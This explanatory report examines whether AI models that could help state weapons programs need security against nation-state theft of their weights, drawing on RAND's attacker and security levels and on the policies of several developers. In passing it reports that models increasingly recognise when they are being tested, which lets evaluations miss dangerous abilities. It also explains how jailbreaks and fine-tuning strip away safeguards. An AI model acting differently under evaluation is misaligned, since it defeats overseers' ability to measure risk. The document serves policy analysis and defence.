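# State Weapons Uplift and the Protection of AI Model Weights from Nation-State Theft

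## What are model weights, weapons-uplift thresholds and security levels?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. AI companies have published safety policies that define, in advance, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Some of these policies set one such level at the point where a model could materially help a state weapons program, meaning a government-backed effort, with expert staff and funds, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A common argument is that states will want to steal a model that can do this, so its developer needs security that can stop the most capable states. Its terms come partly from the companies' policies and partly from a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

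### What a thief gets from the weights

To train a model, a developer runs a program that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The final numbers are the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) put the storage size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in the terabytes. It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

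Without the weights file, a rival who wants the same model has to pay for the computing power to train it, gather the data and know the methods. A thief skips all of that but, according to RAND, still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, but may be able to infer it from the weights. At RAND's price, the sum reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024 and newer models have different costs, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one is a large part of why the file is worth stealing.

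A thief steals model weights by copying a file, so the developer still has its model and may not notice the theft for a long time. The developer also cannot undo the theft, because the thief can make more copies at almost no cost. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both were leaks rather than espionage, but a copy taken by a spy is no easier to recover.

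Stealing a model's weights gives the thief all of that model, but not everything the developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, distinguishes the theft of weights from the theft of training methods. Someone who steals weights has a working model at once, with no further research, while someone who steals a training method can use it in every later model if they have the computers and engineers to apply it. The weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but stealing them does not give the thief the ability to train the model's successor.

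Most people who use a leading model have no access to its weights. They send requests over the internet to a copy on the developer's machines, and the developer controls what goes in and what comes out. Anthropic described several layers of this control when it announced stronger safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. Training makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also monitors for users who have found a way past both. A developer can also ban an account.

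Theft defeats each layer in a different way. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the thief receives it, but anyone who holds the weights can undo it with further training, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out. The classifiers run beside the model on the developer's machines, so a thief can run the model without them. Monitoring covers only the requests that reach the developer, and a thief who uses private hardware sends none. Account bans have no effect because the thief doesn't need an account.

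Users can get past a hosted model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that can lead a model to break its rules. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer called reliable refusal an open problem. But a developer can repair a hosted model after a jailbreak is found, which it can't do for a stolen copy. Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks, and plans to detect them, generate similar examples and train a new classifier on those.

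### Uplift and the actors who receive it

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than without it. Christopher Painter is policy director of METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He writes in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that companies often ask whether a test measures added risk or only shows that a model can do what an internet search already made possible. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which target help with long chains of weapons-related work beyond what people could already do without language models, and leave aside single facts that anyone can look up.

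Because uplift depends on the starting point, thresholds have to specify who is receiving the help. Three kinds of actor recur:

- A novice lacks the knowledge and practical experience to do the work at all.
- An expert team knows its own field but lacks the staff, money and facilities to cover every other part of the job.
- A state weapons program has staff, laboratories and funds, and lacks mainly time and the answers to hard problems that its own specialists have not solved.

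The description of the state program is a generalisation. National programs differ greatly, and a poor or isolated government's program may be closer to the expert team.

How to test for uplift is fairly clear, at least for novices. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment in which researchers recruit capable, determined people with no relevant training and give them basic equipment, public reference material and the AI model. A control group gets the same without the model. If the first group succeeds reasonably often and does better than the second, the model provides uplift. Nobody can run this experiment, since success would mean that a participant had made and released a weapon. Researchers therefore use substitutes: laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or trials in which a human expert stands in for a future model. The most common substitute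 is a set of questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the whole job, so a model that does badly probably doesn't provide uplift, but a good score is only weak evidence that it does.

The design fits a state program badly because it relies on a control group that mostly fails, and a well-funded government program may well succeed without any AI model. Evaluators would instead have to measure whether the model saved time, saved money or led to a better weapon, and there is no pool of comparable programs from which to draw a control group. A state-level uplift threshold (one defined by material help to a state program) is therefore harder to test than one defined by help to novices, and the secrecy around state programs adds to the difficulty.

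Even for novices, the evidence of uplift has been mostly inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, reports that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Policies in if-then form

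These safety policies make if-then commitments. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's version, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it delays deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. Painter credits METR and its advisers with first stating the idea in early 2023. Anthropic called its version a "responsible scaling policy", and other companies chose other names.

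The Carnegie Endowment primer describes one if-then commitment in detail. It applies if a model could advise a malicious actor well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from eliciting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

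The storage condition mentions terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. Every security standard involves a choice, explicit or not, about which attackers it is meant to stop, and these are its in-scope attackers. Anthropic's policy made this choice through numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of deployment and security safeguards. ASL-3, which the company applied to Claude Opus 4, is mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state.

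Anthropic applied ASL-3 to that model before it had determined whether the model needed it. Its policy required the higher level unless the company could establish that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer similarly recommends a buffer. Because most tests are easier than the real task, a developer can act when results suggest that the dangerous ability is close, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

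People who disagree about the pace of AI progress can accept the same if-then policy, which is much of its appeal. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away should expect to pay for little beyond the tests. Painter adds that company managers have a reason to hire security staff early if they see that missing safeguards could one day delay a product.

This form depends heavily on the tests, however. Painter argued in early 2025 that developers were finding it harder to show that a model lacks a given ability, because models kept passing the tasks meant to mark the limit. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. They count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices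 into law. Companies word their thresholds differently.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

A requirement to keep weights "secure" means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND's 2024 report supplied a scale for this, and Painter describes it as very influential on company policies. Its researchers interviewed about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind each operation. Each class includes the capacities of those below it. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attacker class of the same number. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint unchanged in their 2026 report.

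| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts these attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers in opportunistic attacks | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most of these efforts |
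| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, company insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have fewer resources but more access) | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts these attackers |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most of these operations |
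| OC5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

The thousand people in RAND's description of OC5 include not only hackers but also specialists in physical operations and human intelligence (recruiting or planting people inside the target), with "expertise years ahead of the (public) state of the art". They have legal cover, can intercept communications, and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The billion dollars covers only one operation. RAND notes that another attack costs such an actor far less than developing the capability did, so a company that compares its own security budget with the figure in the table will underestimate its opponent.

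SL4 and SL5 concern the same governments but differ in how much those governments commit to an attack. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. For comparison, RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, and a state commits that much only to a target it badly wants. Both levels could be described as "secure against states", but they offer very different protection. A developer at SL4 can likely stop most of a leading state's routine spying, but SL4 doesn't support the same claim once that state makes stealing the weights a top priority.

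The definitions are also worded more weakly at the top level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the higher ones. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top two rows are therefore best read as a summary of divided opinion. They also mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that defense would be much harder for a developer whose own government was willing to use state power against it on home soil.

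*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of SL5 from the RAND report and sets out to turn it into a standard for AI data centres. RAND's levels relate security measures to the attackers those measures would probably stop, but RAND left open which models need which level.

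## How does the argument get from weapons uplift to state-proof security?

The argument from weapons uplift is one way to decide which models need which security level. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six AI abilities that should make a developer adopt costly safeguards. One is the ability to help a moderately resourced state program deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons. His examples of costly safeguards include security that makes the weights hard to steal even for determined outsiders with help from employees. Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer, called his list a sketch and offered no firm conclusions. Getting from such an ability to security against the most capable states takes six premises:

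1. The model would materially help some state weapons programs.
2. Some of the states that it would help want that help.
3. Those states could not get equal help more cheaply in another way.
4. Some states can mount top-tier operations to steal the weights.
5. Security built for weaker attackers would therefore probably fail.
6. The resulting harm is unacceptable.

If all six hold, a developer that keeps such a model needs security against top-tier state operations, which means SL5 on RAND's scale. The argument doesn't show that anyone can build such security, and it leaves other responses open, such as deleting the model.

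### What has to be true for each premise

A model's help is material if it takes a weapons program further than the program's own specialists would have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the matching threshold, CBRN-4, at substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programs that already have expert teams. Its examples were novel weapons design, much faster progress on existing work and a dramatic drop in technical barriers. The help also has to be available from a stolen copy of the model, without the developer's controls. Under the policy, Anthropic's evaluators were therefore to assume that theft was possible, test a version without safety training, do at least some basic further training, and leave a margin for improvements a thief might make in the following months.

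A state would want a model's help with weapons only if it has a weapons program or would start one, and has the staff and computers to use the model. A state with only a mild interest would assign a routine OC4 operation, which SL4 would probably stop, so the argument works only if the model is near the top of some state's list of targets. A state might rank it that high for commercial or military reasons unrelated to CBRN weapons, but then weapons uplift would not explain why the developer needs state-proof security.

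Theft also has to be the easiest way to get the help, counting both expense and the risk of exposure. For a state with an established spy service, one more operation may add quite little of either. The alternatives range from open-weight models to hired scientists, and one of them may remove the motive for theft even if it is not quite as good as the stolen model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a related allowance for models that are no more capable than public models with weaker protection. The company may lower its recommended security for them because the extra security would achieve little.

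The easiest premise to accept is probably that some states can mount top-tier operations, since RAND defined OC5 by what it thinks the most capable states can do. It is harder to establish that anything less than SL5 would probably fail, because RAND doesn't estimate how likely SL4 is to stop an OC5 operation, and its experts disagreed about the higher levels.

Repeated attempts make theft more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and that the attempts are independent. After seven attempts, the attacker has a 52 percent chance of having succeeded at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the developer and the attacker may learn from it, but a leading cyber power has the resources to try again.

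The last premise, that the harm is unacceptable, involves a comparison of costs. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. In principle, he wrote, a safeguard should reduce expected damage by more than it costs, including the cost of delaying or restricting useful applications. For weight security, the expected damage avoided is roughly

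(P₁ − P₂) × Q × D

where P₁ is the chance of theft under weaker security, P₂ is the chance under stronger security, Q is the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, and D is the damage if it does. With invented values of 50 percent for P₁, 10 percent for P₂, 1 percent for Q and $100 billion for D, stronger security avoids $400 million of expected damage. If Q is 10 percent, the figure rises to $4 billion.

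Q is probably the hardest of these to estimate. A government may build a better weapon and never use it, but the weapon still changes what that government can threaten. Karnofsky noted in December 2024 that none of the threat modeling behind his list had yet led to an in-depth public report.

Companies have also said little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies and gave each less than 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Under the paper's standard, a company should pair each capability threshold with a required level of safeguards and use risk modeling to show that the pairing keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit.

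### Matching security to the actors whom the model helps

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used a simpler rule when matching security to thresholds, which is to protect the weights against the attackers whom the model would help to do harm. If a thief can already do everything the model could help with, the theft adds little danger of that kind.

This is why the first thresholds for biological weapons could come with fairly modest security. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an emerging consensus on a threshold for helping non-experts. A model crosses it if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors would need to create a biological threat. Anthropic's version, CBRN-3, concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or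 engineering.

ASL-3 was the security standard for CBRN-3. Anthropic meant it to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, hacktivists and employees, as well as state programs that attack broadly without a specific target. It left out state programs that target the company specifically, for example with new methods of attack or a compromised insider. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build attacks on previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

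The exclusion therefore depends on a test result. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic determined Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. If testing had shown that the model would help state programs, Anthropic would have lost its stated reason for excluding targeted state attacks. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic has since adopted a third version of the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a new public roadmap whose goals include starting research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security.

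A developer that loses one reason to exclude a group of attackers doesn't have to defend against all of them. CBRN-4 is about moderately resourced programs, while the excluded group contains every state program that targets the company, and the strongest of these may gain little from the model. A developer could also exclude attackers because stopping them would cost too much.

Anthropic's treatment of insiders did not follow the rule closely. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 no longer had to cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic does not argue in the footnote that an employee with this access would gain nothing from the model. The change also affects protection against outsiders, because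 a criminal group covered by ASL-3 could work through an excluded employee.

Google DeepMind has used the same rule to justify modest security when the likely thieves are weak. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set its first CBRN threshold at a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It recommended only security level 2 for such a model. The company accepted that a leak could be highly damaging, because defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build. But it reasoned that the actors likely to benefit most were unlikely to be thieves at the level of RAND's OC3.

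The current version, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, keeps this reasoning almost word for word but raises the recommendation to "Security level 2+". This level combines RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples are background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and exercises that simulate advanced hacking groups. RAND puts company insiders and well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, so Google DeepMind now recommends somewhat more security than its own rationale requires. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts the new level as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

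In the framework's entry for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, yet it recommends the same level 2+. It reasons that automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, and that the benefits of higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. A state's interest in a model therefore justifies a higher level only if the harm is also hard to defend against.

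A model that helps state CBRN programs would probably meet both conditions. States would benefit from it, some of them perhaps capable of stealing it, and Google DeepMind already accepts that defenses against certain CBRN threats are hard to build. The company sets no CBRN threshold for state programs and doesn't draw this conclusion itself, but its reasoning suggests security above level 2+. It does recommend level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research at Google. It considers theft of such a model potentially catastrophic if no effective defense exists, and says the whole field would have to adopt the same level.

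### When the state that benefits is not the state that can steal

The argument does not establish that the states the model would help are also the ones that could steal it. It may be true that the model would help some states and that some states can mount top-tier operations, without any one state fitting both descriptions. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes high-skill from low-skill actors and state from non-state actors. But skill at building weapons is separate from skill at breaking into computers, and a government can be good at one and poor at the other.

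Three invented states illustrate the difference. Norland is a leading cyber power with a mature arsenal, and its weapons scientists would learn little from the model. Midland is a mid-sized state that wants weapons it cannot yet build, and its hackers are about as good as a crime syndicate's. Sorland has hackers like Norland's and weapons ambitions like Midland's. The last column of the table gives the level the matching rule would set if each were the only state in the world.

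| State | What the model adds to its weapons program | Best operation it can mount | Security level under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | Little | OC5 | None on weapons grounds |
| Midland | A great deal | OC3 | SL3 |
| Sorland | A great deal | OC5 | SL5 if the theft is a top priority, SL4 if it is routine |

In a world with only Norland and Midland, the rule requires SL3 rather than SL5, even though the model would help one state that wants the help and has no easier source, and the other state can mount top-tier operations. The original argument therefore depends on Sorland. This affects how a developer should interpret its own tests, because the phrase "moderately resourced state programs" in Anthropic's CBRN-4 seems to describe Midland better. A model could cross that threshold without helping any state that is also capable of top-tier theft.

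But real states may be closer to Sorland than the example suggests. A country can have a mature nuclear arsenal and know little about engineered pathogens, so it could be Norland for one class of weapon and Sorland for another. Karnofsky's proposed threshold for state programs covers only chemical and biological weapons, while Anthropic's also covers nuclear and radiological ones. Even a mature program might gain if the model could design something new, which is one of Anthropic's examples of uplift. A developer therefore has to compare the model's strengths with each capable state's gaps for each class of weapon, and much of the information it needs is secret.

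AI may also make Midland's hackers more capable. Karnofsky's list includes a separate threshold for AI that dramatically uplifts the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state. If Midland can use such a model, from any developer, its best operation may exceed OC3, and SL3 would then no longer be enough.

### Hired hackers, resale and onward transfer

Midland could hire others to steal the weights, whereas the argument so far has assumed that each state does so itself. A mid-sized government could afford an OC4 operation, and if it can also find enough skilled people, the rule now requires SL4. Such people may be scarce, since Anthropic counted only about ten non-state groups able to develop the most advanced attacks with state-level resources or backing. Midland is much less likely to be able to buy an OC5 operation, which depends on a leading state's own infrastructure and access.

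Resale gives thieves with no interest in weapons a reason to steal the weights. A criminal group could steal them on speculation and offer them to Midland, or to several governments at once. Midland would then not need to employ hackers or plan a theft. SL3 would still be the right level against a crime syndicate, which is an OC3 attacker, but a seller able to work at OC4 would raise the requirement to SL4. The trade is risky for both sides, because the buyer has to trust that the file is genuine and complete, and the seller cannot stop the first buyer from selling more copies.

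Onward transfer raises the security requirement the most. Suppose Norland steals the model for commercial reasons and then shares it with Midland, an ally. The theft doesn't improve Norland's own weapons, but it gives Midland weapons uplift, and the developer would have needed SL5 to prevent the theft. The model could also spread without Norland intending it, if Midland stole Norland's copy, which the developer can't protect, or if an official in Norland sold it.

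These cases suggest more broadly that security should cover every attacker whose copy of the model might plausibly reach someone it would help. How much a route matters depends on how likely each step is. If Norland has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights, and its copy then has a 2 percent chance of reaching Midland, the chance that Midland gets the model this way is 1 percent. Norland has reasons to keep its copy from reaching Midland, since sharing the model would strengthen another government's arsenal and might expose the theft.

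If copies held by strong states often reach other actors, they could reach terrorists too. Under the broader rule, a developer would then need state-proof security as soon as a model could help novices, possibly well before it could help a state program. Anthropic's reason for excluding targeted state attacks from ASL-3 would fail at the threshold it was meant to cover, and so would Google DeepMind's case for level 2. If strong states keep stolen copies to themselves, a theft by Norland creates no weapons uplift, and the argument again depends on a state like Sorland.

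An intermediate possibility is that a government might share a stolen model with an ally's weapons program but carefully keep it from terrorists. In that case, it makes sense to require state-proof security once a model can help state programs, even if no single state is both a beginner at weapons development and able to carry out top-tier theft. A developer can't determine by testing the model whether governments would behave this way, because that is a question about alliances and proliferation.

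## What do developers' policies and the law require at this level?

Anthropic adopted a threshold for state weapons programs in March 2025 and replaced it less than eleven months later. Its current policy has no threshold based on helping a state's CBRN program. For the nearest equivalents, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet roughly SL4, one level below what the argument calls for, but does not commit to reaching that level itself. Other developers mostly plan for weaker attackers, and lawmakers have largely let companies decide which attackers to defend against.

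### From state programs to scarce specialists

Anthropic introduced CBRN-4, its threshold for moderately resourced state programs, in version 2.1 of its policy and kept it in version 2.2. An appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave a narrower working definition, under which the model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The state program is the standard the team has to reach, but the team does not have to work for a state. The definition covers only biology, so it gave evaluators no equivalent test for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

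Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to explain in a later update. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Its only description of ASL-4 security was a short phrase about state-level thieves in the entry for AI R&D-5, a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic treated ASL-4 as the minimum for those models and expected that they might need something stronger.

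Anthropic never provided the explanation of ASL-4. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stopped using ASLs to define future safeguards. The company had found fixed lists of controls too rigid and now preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its models and which actors the argument should cover. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, because it no longer wanted to make commitments that held regardless of what competitors did.

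Version 3.0 replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross it by significantly helping threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new threshold keeps the phrase "moderately resourced" from CBRN-4 but drops "state programs". The weapons thresholds also no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

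Anthropic rewrote this threshold in version 3.3, in May 2026, and recorded no further change to it in July. As it stands in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to take a weapon from design to use, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes make the terms more exact:

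- An example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs.
- The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.
- The comparison is with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is a lower bar than "far beyond" it.

This is close to the 2025 appendix. In both, evaluators ask whether a model could bring people with recent doctorates up to the level of the world's best specialists. Those people could work for a state program or a well-funded private group. But a state that already employs world-leading specialists would gain little of the help the threshold measures. Of the invented states in the previous section, the test therefore fits Midland much better than Norland, as CBRN-4 did.

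### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

For each threshold in version 3.4, Anthropic lists its own plan in one column and its recommendations for all frontier developers in another. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For novel weapons, the plan and the recommendations differ greatly.

Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers. The plan does not specify any increase in weight security above ASL-3, which does not cover theft by state programs that target Anthropic or by insiders who can get access to the weights.

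Anthropic's reasons for the insider exclusion fit ordinary weapons better than novel ones. In the changelog to version 2.2, it argued that CBRN-3 threats involve large numbers of people using models without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. The novel-weapons threshold, however, concerns a small number of capable teams, each of which would need only one stolen copy.

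In its recommendations column, Anthropic writes that a developer should be able to argue strongly that threat actors, even those with ample money and staff, will not become significantly more likely to cause this kind of catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of governance. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet its own recommendations continuously for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, but it does not write this about novel weapons.

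Anthropic mentions top-tier states only under a different threshold, automated R&D. A model crosses it if it can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. A developer of such a model should be able to argue that no user, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4. It is much stricter about insiders here than under ASL-3, and wants controls that would hold even against the company's chief executive.

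This threshold could cover a model that transforms a state's weapons research, including nuclear research. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current systems. A model could therefore become very useful to weapons scientists without triggering the threshold, unless it had also sped up AI research. The policy does treat states as possible users. Until October 2026, Anthropic had a public goal of building an internal team and system that could find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the aim was to stay ahead of even state-sponsored groups with large teams. That goal concerned jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons and did not address the theft of model weights.

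Anthropic has made some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. A model that crosses only the novel-weapons threshold triggers neither commitment. Anthropic would still have to discuss in its next public risk report whether the model had crossed that threshold and whether Anthropic met the recommended standard, and it could still choose to pause.

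In a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated that it had met the automated R&D threshold. It based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. So by Anthropic's own account, it has met the only threshold for which it mentions top-tier states, and that threshold concerns AI research rather than weapons.

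Later that month, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece reports in *Anthropic* that one purpose was to better protect model weights before training began. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay precautionary and said no security incident had prompted it.

### Why SL4 fits badly with a top-priority target

RAND designed SL4 to stop most of a leading state's standard operations and reserved SL5 for its top-priority operations. A model that could automate both weapons research and AI research would presumably be a top priority. If a state treated it as one, SL4 would offer no assurance of stopping the theft. Yet Anthropic asks for a strong argument that theft would not make even a user backed by a top-tier state more dangerous. SL4 falls short of this even against standard operations, because it likely stops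 only "most" of them.

Anthropic provides one way to reconcile the two. It would set security according to the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so participants in such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime bound every government capable of an OC5 operation, the strongest remaining attacker might be capable only of OC4, and SL4 would be the right level.

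No agreement obliges the United States or China to leave the other country's models alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises steps by the White House towards an incident hotline with China and calls for further coordination on safety, but a hotline doesn't create that obligation. Until an agreement does, the strongest plausible attackers are capable of OC5 operations, so Anthropic's own method of setting the security level points to SL5.

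Someone could also defend SL4 by arguing that theft need not lead to harm, but this defense is weak for automated R&D. Anthropic's standard is about whether a user becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe, and a top-tier state might use a stolen model cautiously. However, one of Anthropic's stated concerns is a rapid disruption of the global balance of power, which a state could cause just by getting ahead with a stolen model.

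A more practical explanation is that Anthropic recommended the highest level it thought developers could reach, though it does not give this reason. Its own plan for automated R&D includes research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", which goes beyond SL4. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched those projects and set more detailed goals for them. In 2025 it had also expected that a model in this class might need more than ASL-4. In Version 3, stronger security remains a research program, while the recommended level for the industry is no higher than roughly SL4.

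SL4 is easier to justify for novel weapons. The team in Anthropic's example has millions of dollars, which puts it between RAND's budgets for an OC3 operation (up to $1 million) and an OC4 operation (up to $10 million). Such a team is unlikely to also have a leading state's infrastructure and access, so SL4 would probably leave some margin. SL4 is too low if a state like Sorland wants the model for its own weapons program, or if a stronger state steals the model and passes it on.

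### How other developers set the level

Google DeepMind doesn't recommend SL5 either. It recommends level 4 for the full automation of AI research and only level 2+ for CBRN weapons, whereas Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for both automated R&D and novel weapons.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. The expert need not work for a state.

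For a High model, OpenAI requires its own High standard of security, which it defines through practices such as layered defenses, access controls and monitoring rather than by a RAND level. It had not yet written a Critical standard in that version, but it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's current plan for novel weapons, because OpenAI could not continue under the weaker standard. OpenAI has since designated a model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cyberattacks, not for weapons. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause.

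Microsoft and xAI were more modest about which attackers they could stop. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and wrote that security for its critical level needed further work and investment. xAI claimed in its August 2025 framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor. Meta distinguishes state from non-state actors when considering who might use a model to do harm, not who might steal it.

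The table compares the thresholds closest to the argument.

| Policy and threshold | Whom the model would help | Security for the weights | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programs | ASL-4 expected but never specified | Company commitment, which it could relax if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026: novel weapons | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | At least ASL-3 in its own plan; roughly SL4 recommended | Only the ASL-3 part is a company plan |
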